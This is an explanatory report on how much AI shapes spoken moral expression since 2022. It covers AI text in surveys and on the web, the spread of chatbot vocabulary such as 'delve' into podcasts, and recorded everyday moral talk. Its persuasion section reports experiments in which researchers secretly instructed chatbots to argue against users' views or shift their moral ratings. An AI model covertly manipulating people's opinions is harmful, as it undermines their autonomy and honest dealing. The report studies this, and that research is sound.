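# Spoken and In-Person Moral Expression Since 2022: How Free of AI It Is and Whom It Represents

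## What counts as moral expression with low exposure to AI

Moral expression is any use of words in which a person judges, justifies, blames, praises, apologises or says what ought to be done. It need not contain a word like "wrong" or "duty". A juror who says of a defendant, "He knew she couldn't pay it back and he lent it anyway," is blaming him. "I read your letters, and I had no business doing that" is an apology. A legislator says what ought to be done by telling a chamber debating assisted dying that the law should not decide how much pain a person must bear.

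Social scientists collect people's moral statements to learn what they think is right, and why. *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2026) reviews how economists use people's own words, typed or spoken, to study motives and narratives. AI researchers want the same material to train systems on human values, or to test whether a system's moral judgements resemble people's. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which underlie chatbots and produce text by predicting likely continuations.

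Much of the recent work on everyday morality draws on one forum, Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and strangers rule on who was at fault. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses the forum's verdicts, at least 50 for every post. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares human and LLM judgements on 22,451 dilemmas and 684,360 comments from the second half of 2024. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses posts from the first three months of 2025, because older ones may already be in a model's training data. Newer posts, however, may be partly written by a model.

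The usual dividing line is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Records from before then cannot show what people think about questions that arose later, and readers often cannot tell whether a person wrote a newer text. For this reason, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) used conversational podcasts in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*. They wanted spontaneous speech, whose wording the speaker chooses in the moment, rather than scripted speech, which the speaker reads or recites. They hoped to lower exposure, which is the degree to which AI shaped a recorded statement.

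### The written baseline

Judging whether speech has low exposure to AI requires a figure for writing to compare it with. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much text LLMs had written or substantially changed in four kinds of document between January 2022 and September 2024. They analysed 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 corporate press releases, 304.3 million job advertisements and 15,919 United Nations press releases. By the end of each series, the share was about 18% for complaints, up to 24% for corporate releases, nearly 14% for UN releases and just under 10% for advertisements from small firms. The method flagged only 1.5% of complaints and 2–3% of corporate releases from before ChatGPT, so it produces few false positives.

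Growth in all four had slowed by 2024. Liang and colleagues suggest either that most people inclined to use AI were already doing so, or that text from newer models had become harder to detect. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The web as a whole has shown no such slowdown. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, but on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's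 release.

Both teams used the same archive and largely the same detector, Open Pangram. Language cannot explain the gap between 10% and 24%, since Visokay and colleagues found English pages more affected than others. But Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's misses and false alarms and weighted their sample to match the whole archive. Any such figure depends a good deal on how researchers process the detector's results.

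None of this is moral argument. Newspaper opinion pieces come closer, but they show signs of AI use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports AI text in about 9% of 186,000 articles from summer 2025. In a separate comparison covering the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times more likely to contain AI text than news articles from the same papers.

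Forum argument seems to contain much less AI text. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) studied 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and found the least machine text in those devoted to discussion. In the politics forum, the share of comments they flagged peaked at 1.28% in September 2023. But they flagged only near-certain cases and left out comments shorter than 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), such as one-line verdicts on a stranger's quarrel. Their data also stop in December 2024, and more than half of the rise that Visokay and colleagues measured on the web came after that.

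### Typed survey answers

Many researchers collect moral expression by asking for it in a text box on a web form. Published figures for AI use in these responses range from 1% to 45%, mostly because they count different things.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 34% said they had used an LLM to help answer open-ended questions. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, gives the breakdown for the roughly 800 respondents: about a quarter used AI sometimes and fewer than 10% very often. These figures are shares of people, not of answers.

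Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all at least weekly users, against 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. The workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so someone who used ChatGPT on just one of them counted toward the 68% but barely affected the 1%.

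That 1% leaves out help from other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not see, though about three-quarters of the workers also used them more than once a month. It also covers all kinds of studies, including many that asked for no opinion. In 55% of the assisted submissions, AI supplied something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or an evaluation. That comes to about 3,900 submissions, or one in 180 overall, but the rate must be higher among studies that asked for attitudes.

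Self-reported AI use is also low this year. In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,201 German residents on Prolific in June 2026. Six percent said they used AI to produce or choose answers, 73% reported no use at all, and the rest said they used it for minor language revisions. By contrast, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory found evidently machine-made responses in up to 45% of submissions.

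Detectors can't reliably tell whether a survey answer was written with AI. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested six existing detectors on a mix of human answers from three pre-2020 surveys and answers produced by LLMs. Each detector's score is how often it rates a random AI answer as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best detectors scored 0.79 to 0.93 on answers written entirely by AI and 0.55 to 0.74 on human answers polished by AI. When an AI agent filled in the entire survey in the manner of a particular person, most scores were between 0.50 and 0.65.

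Speech is not automatically freer of AI than writing. A spoken setting in which AI had shaped 5% of statements would show much less AI influence than corporate press releases, but possibly more than an average Prolific study.

### Five routes into a spoken record

AI can affect a spoken statement at several points between the first thought and the stored text. Suppose Maureen, a retired nurse, is going to speak at a public meeting on assisted dying, and a university will record it.

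Absorption is when a person speaks without AI's help but uses words or views they picked up from it earlier. Maureen, for example, has been asking a chatbot about her husband's illness for a year, and has adopted some of its phrases and perhaps some of its opinions. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that absorption happens, at least with words, in unscripted podcasts.

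AI can shape spoken expression during preparation, by drafting or editing what a person later says or reads aloud. For example, a speaker might paste her notes into a chatbot the night before a meeting and ask for a three-minute speech. The recording would have her own voice and pauses, even though the chatbot drafted the words.

AI can influence what people say in person through mediation, when it asks the questions, briefs the participants, moderates, or summarises what a group said. For example, the organisers of a meeting might have an LLM write both a two-page briefing for participants and the chair's questions. Survey researchers are already trying typed versions of this. For *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), 1,800 people took a web survey in which chatbots prompted them to elaborate and sorted their answers into categories.

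In live prompting, a device feeds a person words as they speak. For example, someone in the audience asks Maureen a hostile question, and she reads out a reply from the phone in her lap, which has been listening.

The last source of AI exposure is transcription. Maureen said, "It's, I don't know, it's cruel, is what it is." The software stores "It is cruel," which keeps her judgement but removes her hesitation. Even researchers who choose speech to avoid AI text use AI transcription. When a podcast had no transcript, Anderson and colleagues made one with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model.

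A setting is insulated from a route when that route is closed or hard to use, so insulation has to be judged separately for each route. Taking Maureen's phone at the door would stop the live prompting but would do nothing about the year of conversations before it.

All five routes need watching because small exposures add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that each route touches 10% of statements, independently of the others. Then about 59% of statements (0.9 to the fifth power) are untouched by any route, and about 41% have some exposure. Closing one route completely raises the untouched share only to about 66%.

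That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the five routes act independently. The share of clean statements would be 90% if all five touched the same tenth of statements, and only 50% if they never overlapped. Some clustering seems likely for the routes that depend on a speaker's habits, given that 5% of the workers in the data of Sehgal and colleagues accounted for 64% of assisted submissions. Mediation and transcription depend on whoever runs the event and tend to affect everybody in the room or nobody, so an average of 10% across many archives could mean that one archive in ten is entirely affected.

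### Composed, endorsed, independent

"Maureen's own words" can mean three things. A statement is composed if the speaker chose its wording, endorsed if the speaker stands by it, and independent if the speaker would have held the view without AI.

People often approve of text they did not write. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions, then received an AI version to edit until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated the writers of those paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme and 3.7 points less angry on a 100-point scale.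 Most writers had said they would not want to seem more extreme. A person's approval of a text is therefore weak evidence that it expresses their view as strongly or as angrily as they would have.

It is harder to see whether a person's views are independent of AI. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated autocomplete tool, and analysed the logs of 1,291 such sessions. Writers often took up the tool's ideas before they had finished forming their own. Topics it suggested tended to appear in the final essay even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly, yet the writers felt fully in control. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose stated attitudes moved toward the assistant's position after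 they wrote with it. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In all of these studies, the researchers biased the tool on purpose, so the results show that such influence is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is.

Suppose a man who opposes letting felons vote writes an essay with a tool like that and changes his mind without noticing why. An hour later, with no device near him, he tells his sister, "He's done his time. You don't get to charge him twice." He composed that statement himself and would defend it, but without the tool he would have said the opposite, so it fails the test of independence.

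A recording of a conversation cannot show whether a speaker's moral view is independent of AI, because that depends on what the speaker would have thought without it. Experimenters study this by comparing a group that uses an AI tool with one that doesn't. They can estimate how far the tool moved the group's views, but not which members would have changed their minds anyway.

Whether a view borrowed from a chatbot counts as a person's own depends on the purpose of the research. A pollster who wants to know what people now believe can probably count any view they endorse, since everyone gets their views from somewhere, whether a chatbot or a priest. A linguist needs speech that people composed themselves. Anyone using human judgements to train or test an AI system also needs to know where the views came from, because some of what is collected as human opinion may be an earlier model's output.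 In Zulkey's article, Janet Xu, one of the researchers behind the Prolific survey, distinguishes using an LLM to sharpen an idea one already has from using it to borrow a description of what other people think. The second use also raises a worry about variety, because it pulls everyone toward the same answer.

### Whom a clean record speaks for

How insulated a setting is from AI and whom it represents are separate questions. A group of speakers is representative when its views match those of a stated population within a known error. Organisers can make a group more representative through sortition, which means choosing participants by lottery, usually with adjustments for traits such as age and sex. Analysts can correct some imbalances afterwards by weighting. Neither step removes AI from what the participants say. Röttger and colleagues recruited writers who matched the British census on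 age, gender and race, and most of them still preferred the AI's paragraph. Conversely, a private argument between two sisters may be almost perfectly insulated from AI, but it represents only their own views.

Removing AI-assisted answers to reduce a dataset's exposure to AI can also change whom it represents. In the Prolific survey, men, Black respondents, Republicans and graduates were more likely than others to report using AI on their answers. Removing every assisted answer would therefore leave fewer of these people in the sample.

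## How AI changes what people say unaided

The best evidence that absorption changes unaided speech comes from podcasts, and it concerns words rather than opinions.

### Counting ChatGPT's words in podcasts

Yakura and colleagues have revised their paper since 2024, and the numbers differ between versions. The version current in July 2026 is based on 824,634 English-language podcast episodes (737,083 hours of talk) published between January 2017 and April 2026.

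To find out whether speakers were picking up ChatGPT's vocabulary, they first needed to know what that vocabulary was. They took scientific abstracts that predate ChatGPT, asked three OpenAI models to polish, improve or rephrase them, and compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after. A word's "GPT score" is the difference in log-odds:

GPT score = ln[p(edited) / (1 − p(edited))] − ln[p(human) / (1 − p(human))]

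Here p is the share of documents that contain the word at least once. A positive score means the models add the word more often than they remove it. "Delve" had the highest score. When GPT-3.5 Turbo edited one set of abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. With the same increase in odds, a word found in one of every 1,000 originals would appear in about 276 of every 1,000 edited versions.

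The team next had to exclude people reading aloud. They used software that tells voices apart to check ten minutes from the middle of each episode, and kept the episode if at least two people exchanged at least four turns. So few religious podcasts passed this check in a trial run that the team left the category out. Because two people can also read a script to each other, three research assistants listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous each one sounded, going only by fillers, repetitions, hesitations and self-corrections. Five or more of these in 30 seconds counted as spontaneous. The team then trained a classifier on the ratings, and it sorted new episodes with about 90% accuracy.

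This filter catches speech read from a script, but not speech prepared with AI. A guest who asked ChatGPT for talking points and then stumbled through them in his own words would easily pass. Some of what Yakura and colleagues measured may therefore come from speakers who prepared with ChatGPT rather than from speakers who had absorbed its language.

The hardest part was estimating how often people would have said these words if ChatGPT had never appeared, because word use changes for many reasons. In the same podcasts, for example, "pandemic" and "vaccine" fell steeply after 2022 for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The team used the synthetic control method, which economists developed for cases like California's tobacco control programme, where there is no obvious comparison. Analysts using this method build a comparison from a weighted mix of other cases.

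For "delve", the other cases are words. Yakura and colleagues began with words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. They threw out the 20 closest in meaning to "delve", since a person who starts saying "delve" may say its synonyms less, and that would spoil the comparison. From the rest they kept the 100 whose use had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release. Then they chose weights, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, so that the weighted average tracked "delve" as closely as possible until November 2022. After that date the same average estimates how often people would have said "delve" anyway:

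gap in month t = use of "delve" − (w₁ × use of word 1 + … + w₁₀₀ × use of word 100)

"Use" here means the share of that month's episodes that contain the word. The estimate would be wrong if ChatGPT also changed the use of the comparison words. The team chose those words to make this unlikely, but they acknowledge they can't rule it out.

In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above its comparison 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, the team repeated the procedure on each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. None departed from its own comparison as sharply as "delve" did. Education and business podcasts showed rises of 32% and 31%, though the education figure falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. A sample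 drawn without regard to topic showed a weak rise of 9%, and sports podcasts showed a slight fall of 7%. The 44% figure therefore applies to people who discuss science and technology in front of an audience, and most speakers' use of the word probably rose much less.

Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 rose in use and eight fell. The rise was statistically credible for 13 words, and the fall for two. When the team tested 28 earlier months as false release dates for ChatGPT, the average effect vanished.

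Anderson and colleagues found something similar with far less material. They collected 1,326 episodes of 17 popular science and technology podcasts, totalling 22.1 million words, with the same number of episodes from each show before and after 2022. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to LLMs, 20 occurred in the podcasts; 14 became more common and six less common. "Surpass" went from 1.47 to 3.53 uses per million words, and "boast" from 0.82 to 1.98. "Delve" rose by 47%, from 2.93 to 4.30, but this was not statistically significant because the word was used only roughly 31 times before and 50 times after. "Realm" and "crucial", both supposedly typical of chatbots, fell by 18% and 25%. On a weighted average, use of the 20 words rose by about 23%. Use of their synonyms, 87 of which occurred, rose by about 3%, which is indistinguishable from no change; 42 became more common and 45 less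 common.

The synonyms make a general rise in formal vocabulary unlikely, but they don't establish that ChatGPT was responsible. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no counterfactual and that many of these words were already spreading before 2022. LLMs may have amplified an existing trend. Some of the increases also have other explanations. "Align" rose by 37% in technology podcasts during years when guests often talked about aligning AI with human values. The researchers matched the number of episodes from each period, but not the number of words. Lex Fridman's long interview show supplies about 21% of the words from before 2022 and 31% of those from after it, so words that he and his guests favor would seem to become more common even if nobody had changed how they talk.

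The evidence for a causal effect therefore comes mainly from Yakura and colleagues. The smaller study is useful as a check because a different team, using different podcasts and a simpler method, found a rise of about the same size for "delve".

### The fall of "delve"

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped. Over the last six months of Yakura and colleagues' data, it was below its comparison everywhere they report a figure: by 15% in science and technology, 11% in education, 30% in business and 35% in the general sample. In the general sample, the fall was nearly four times the size of the earlier rise.

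Two developments roughly coincided with the decline of "delve" in speech. OpenAI put a newer model, GPT-4o, on ChatGPT's free tier in May 2024, and its models were using "delve" less and less. When editing abstracts, GPT-5 uses the word less than people do. Meanwhile, the press and social media had made "delve" notorious as a sign of AI writing. The change of models would explain a drift back to the old level, but it less easily explains a fall below that level, because words that ChatGPT avoids did not generally become rarer in speech. More likely, people began to avoid "delve" because it made them sound like a machine.

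This makes marker words an unreliable test of whether a set of transcripts is free of AI influence. A test that counted "delve" would rate ordinary podcasts from early 2026 as less influenced by AI than podcasts from 2021. But the low count would itself be a result of AI, since speakers would be avoiding a word that chatbots made embarrassing.

A high count also reveals little about any one speaker. Even when "delve" appeared in 44% more science episodes than expected from the comparison, about 69% of the episodes with the word (100 of every 144) would have contained it without ChatGPT, and nobody can tell which ones. The method works for comparing large collections over time, provided there is a comparison series, but it can't show whether ChatGPT influenced a single transcript.

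Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" was still above comparison levels when use of "delve" had fallen, so a researcher could use a newer list of words. But the scores come from three OpenAI models released by April 2024, and people now use chatbots from many companies, whose wording differs. Use of the listed words may also fall once the list becomes well known, as happened with "delve".

### Picking up a word without noticing

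Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, because population-level changes in podcast speech cannot show that talking to a chatbot changes how a particular person speaks.

Each participant played 12 rounds of a guessing game with a chatbot, typing questions to work out which of six pictures it was describing, and then described the right picture aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup" or "repair" rather than "fix", with the word chosen at random for each participant. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When asked whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language, only 15 of the 496 participants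 (3%) identified the pattern.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that these people already preferred "mug." The experiment doesn't show whether the habit lasts longer than the three minutes people spent on puzzles. People may also have kept the game's words because they were describing the new pictures for an imagined future player of the same game and had reason to think those words would help.

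People have this effect on each other too. Yakura and colleagues note that AI's effect is about as large as the one researchers find when two people talk to each other. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that people match a partner's words more closely when they believe the partner is a computer. One difference is that millions of people use the same few chatbots, whereas a person's friends all talk differently.

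### Whether views travel as words do

Starting to say "mug" does not involve changing one's mind about anything. The podcast evidence also has little to do with morality. Of the 34 words that Anderson and colleagues looked for, only "commendable" clearly expresses moral praise, and it never came up in 22.1 million words of talk. Neither did "laudable", "praiseworthy" or "meritorious", which were on their list of synonyms. Finding out whether chatbots change what people think is right requires experiments on opinion.

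The most realistic of these studies, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

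The 21 points fit with other work on open persuasion. In four experiments covering 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026) found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. They trace the advantage to the amount of information an AI can produce quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study of British political opinions, found that between 36% and 42% of the initial shift from talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

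Velez and colleagues conclude that such experiments overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency could use it.

Moral advice may be different, though, because the user starts the conversation. Few people ask a chatbot about economic policy week after week, but a woman deciding whether to report a colleague for stealing may ask it what to do and want an answer. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, in which 68% had asked AI for advice. The figure covers all kinds of advice and counts someone who asked once the same as someone who asks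 every day, so it shows how many young people AI could influence rather than how many it has influenced.

Several recent experiments have tested moral judgement directly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either for following unbreakable rules or for choosing the best outcome, exchanging about 50 messages with it on average. The researchers then estimated separately how much each person favoured rules and outcomes, because someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save five may care a great deal about the rule or only a little about the five.

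Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for without changing the other. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their attachment to outcomes. Two weeks later, with no further contact, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. But the follow-up used the same dilemmas people had discussed, so some people may have remembered a verdict rather than adopted a principle. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the shifts carried over to people's opinions of public policies, which is harder to explain by memory.

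*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary conversation. Fifty-three young people in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed the cases aloud with a chatbot that answered in text. In half the cases, the researchers had secretly told the chatbot to lower ratings that started above 5 and raise those that started below 5. When it tried to lower ratings, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it tried to raise them, which happened with only 26 people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made small talk about the other cases.

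The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, but their ratings might have moved that way without it, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, whether or not anyone argues with them. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out, though a chatbot that sometimes pushed people toward the extremes would have been a more direct test. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer was small and inconsistent, so someone may rate an act as less wrong after such a conversation and still want the same penalty.

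Two further studies differ on how firm these changes are. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, published in 2026, used the trolley problem, in which a person can save several lives by diverting a runaway trolley toward someone or by pushing someone into its path. More than 30% of participants reversed their judgement after reading an LLM's counterarguments, although the study had no comparison group that read a human's. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethics, found robot advisers about as influential as human ones, but people often went back toward their first preference once they heard a different view. People hear different views all the time outside the laboratory.

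In most of these experiments, the researchers told the AI which view to promote. Absorption mostly involves chatbots with no instructions to persuade, and the evidence on those conflicts. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports a clear effect when a model argues for a side and none when it converses in its default, informational way. In *The AI's Poker Face*, a 2026 experiment with spoken conversation, opinions shifted even when the AI had no instructions to persuade. Neither result is about moral advice, and the null result may not apply there, because a chatbot that answers "Should I report her?" is more likely to take a position than one explaining a tax policy.

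A rough calculation suggests how much chatbots might shift the average view in a recorded population. If 20% of speakers have discussed the question with a chatbot, the conversation moved them by 10 points on average, and 40% of that change remains, the population average shifts by 0.8 points (0.2 × 10 × 0.4), assuming all the chatbots pushed the same way. The first two numbers are guesses, but doubling both would raise the shift to only about 3 points. Some individuals could still have changed their minds completely.

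### Does influenced speech still count as human evidence?

AI developers have their own reason to care about this. Models trained largely on the output of other models can lose variety from one generation to the next, a problem known as model collapse. One reassurance has been that fresh human language would keep the process anchored to something outside it. Yakura and colleagues reject this reassurance, and say that human language can no longer serve as an "independent external anchor". Their argument comes to roughly this:

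1. People pick up words from chatbots and use them when no chatbot is present.
2. They do it without noticing, so neither they nor a researcher can take the borrowed part out again.
3. The chatbots come from a few companies, so they push a great many people in the same direction, including some who never use them.
4. Something can be an independent check on AI only if AI has not influenced it.

It follows that human language is not an independent check.

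The first premise is well supported, at least for English-speaking podcasters in 2023 and 2024. The second is true of the experiment but less true of the world. Hardly anyone in the experiment noticed the chatbot's synonyms, but many people seem to have noticed "delve" and dropped it after the press pointed it out. Nobody can point out a slight leaning toward leniency in the same way, so people may find it harder to drop a judgement they picked up from AI than a word.

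The third premise rests partly on a simulation. Yakura and colleagues modelled 2,000 speakers who mostly copy their neighbours, and added one source with a fixed word preference and direct contact with between 0.5% and 10% of them. The source's preferred word also spread among speakers who had no direct contact with it. This shows how people who don't use AI could pick up its vocabulary from people who do, but Yakura and colleagues assumed the copying rather than measuring it. They also modelled only one source, and they acknowledge that people's use of AI has since spread across many models and companies. This weakens the premise to the extent that those models differ.

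One objection to the whole argument is that people can change their vocabulary without changing their judgement. Suppose Maureen, the retired nurse at the meeting on assisted dying, now says that patients' wishes are "pivotal" where she once said that they matter most. Her view has not changed. This seems to me a decisive objection to inferring moral change from podcast word counts.

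## Recorded conversation, podcasts and sermons

To study moral judgement in speech, researchers need recordings of people blaming, thanking and excusing one another, because they can learn little about it from counting words in podcasts. The most natural source of such recordings is ordinary talk, which psychologists have sampled since 2001 by giving people a recorder to carry around.

### The Electronically Activated Recorder

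The Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR) is now a smartphone app that intermittently records less than a minute of whatever is audible. *Cross-species conversations* (Jonkoski, Lorig and colleagues, 2026) gives five random recordings an hour as an example. Participants know they are carrying a recorder but not when it is running, and their awareness of it fades within about two hours. The project behind *Grandchild contact and grandparents’ positive and negative emotions in daily life* recorded 30 seconds every seven minutes, or about 137 recordings and 69 minutes of sound over a 16-hour day.

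Talk gathered this way is about as well insulated from AI as speech can be. People can't prepare for a recording they don't know is happening, and no researcher asks them questions that an AI might have written. Live prompting is possible, but few people read from a screen during a family argument. AI can still influence the record through absorption, and through transcription if software does it. In the grandparents' project, trained research assistants transcribed everything by hand.

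### How much everyday talk is moral

In 2023, psychologists published a count of moral talk in 50,961 EAR snippets from 542 Americans. At least three trained students read the transcript of each snippet and marked it as moral or not. They sorted the moral ones using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each with an opposite such as harm or cheating. The psychologists added a category called "thin morality" for general words such as "wrong" or "ought". They left out snippets of fewer than three words.

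The coders found one of the five concerns in 3.9% of snippets and thin morality in another 0.8%, for a total of 4.7%. When the team asked 581 other people how much of their own daily conversation touched on morality, the estimates were much higher, averaging 21.5% across four versions of the question. The average was 25.2% when people were asked outright and 17.9% when morality was one of 15 topics on a list. The team also used a language model trained on about 7,000 hand-coded posts to label 111,886 private Facebook updates, and it marked 2.2% as moral.

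The psychologists concluded that morality may matter less in daily life, or at least in daily talk, than scholars and the public suppose. But the two main figures measure different things. The 581 people estimated the share of conversations that touched on morality, while the recorder captured 30-second samples. Suppose a couple talk for 20 minutes over dinner, mostly about their car, and spend one minute on whether his brother should have borrowed it without asking. They might well count that conversation as touching on morality, but a 30-second recording started at a random point would have only about a 7.5% chance of catching any of the moral part. Both figures could therefore be roughly right.

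The 4.7% is also less certain than it looks. The coders scored 0.80 on an index of agreement designed for rare labels. For a yes-or-no label, that means two coders agreed about 90% of the time. But two coders who each marked 4.7% of the snippets at random would agree about 91% of the time, because both would leave nearly everything unmarked. Individual coders may have marked more than 4.7%, so they weren't necessarily guessing, but the result does show that it is hard to recognise a moral remark in half a minute of someone else's talk.

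Sarcasm makes praise harder to identify, since "Well, that was kind of him" can express thanks or contempt. When Jonkoski and colleagues studied how people talk to their pets, they first tried to code whether owners sounded annoyed, apologetic or sarcastic. Coders could not reliably tell even a positive tone from a negative one, so the researchers stopped coding tone and judged praise and scolding by the words alone.

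### What 100,000 moral snippets would take

The team calculated the pooled rate of 4.7% by dividing the number of moral snippets from all participants by the total number of snippets, so people who talked more had more influence on it. The collection therefore holds about 2,400 moral snippets (0.047 × 50,961), or an average of between four and five per person.

At that rate, a researcher who wanted 100,000 moral snippets would need about 2.1 million snippets of speech from roughly 22,600 people. They would need even more recordings, because much of a day is silent. In the grandparents' project, only 67,572 of 147,990 sound files contained any audible sound, and some of those held only background noise. At the same proportion, 2.1 million snippets of speech would take at least 4.6 million recordings.

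Someone then has to code the clips. Jonkoski and colleagues' coders spent about a minute and a half on each one. At that pace, three coders would need a combined 160,000 hours or so, which is close to 90 years of full-time work. Marking a transcript as moral or not should be quicker than listening for 30 features of pet talk, but even at a quarter of the time it would take more than 20 years. Software could screen the transcripts first, but then what counts as moral would depend on a model's classifications.

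### What the snippets contain and leave out

Everyday moral talk consists mostly of small remarks. In *Eavesdropping on Character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues coded EAR recordings from 186 people for acts such as showing sympathy or gratitude, and found that some people consistently did these things more than others. Everyday moral talk also includes blame, complaint and gossip. A typical remark might be "Three weeks, and she never even rang him." The speaker condemns someone without using a moral word, and doesn't explain why three weeks is too long because the listener already knows.

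Stated reasons are therefore likely to be scarce, and so are unusual dilemmas, since few people discuss assisted dying or whether to report a colleague in any given week. People talk more about ordinary subjects. Jonkoski and colleagues found that pet owners spoke to their pets in 9.2% of the snippets in which the owners spoke, about twice the share that the 2023 team marked as moral.

The 542 speakers were also an odd mixture of adults in Atlanta who took part in a meditation study, breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had recently separated from a spouse, and adults over 65. The psychologists used these groups because they had access to the recordings. Purity came up more often than fairness, largely because of the meditation group, whose training may have led to more spiritual talk.

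All of these recordings predate ChatGPT. *Dispositional mindfulness in daily life* (Kaplan, Raison and colleagues, 2018) reported on the meditation group, and papers on the other three groups had appeared by 2020. Newer papers still use old recordings. Jonkoski and colleagues' paper, published in August 2026, appears to use the same four archives. *Empathy is associated with older adults’ social behaviors and verbal emotional expressions* uses recordings made around Austin, Texas, in 2016 and 2017. No team seems to have published a comparable collection recorded after 2022. The existing archives are free of chatbot influence, but they can't show what people think about anything that has happened since they were recorded.

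Privacy rules limit what a new collection could offer. The recorder picks up everyone within earshot, but only the person carrying it has agreed to take part. *Collecting Self-reported Physical Activity and Posture Data Using Audio-based Ecological Momentary Assessment* notes that recording ambient sound calls for safeguards for bystanders as well as participants. For ethical reasons, the grandparents' project transcribed only the participants' speech, so its record of a quarrel would contain only one side. Participants could also delete recordings they considered private. People may be most likely to delete arguments and confessions, which would contain much of the moral talk.

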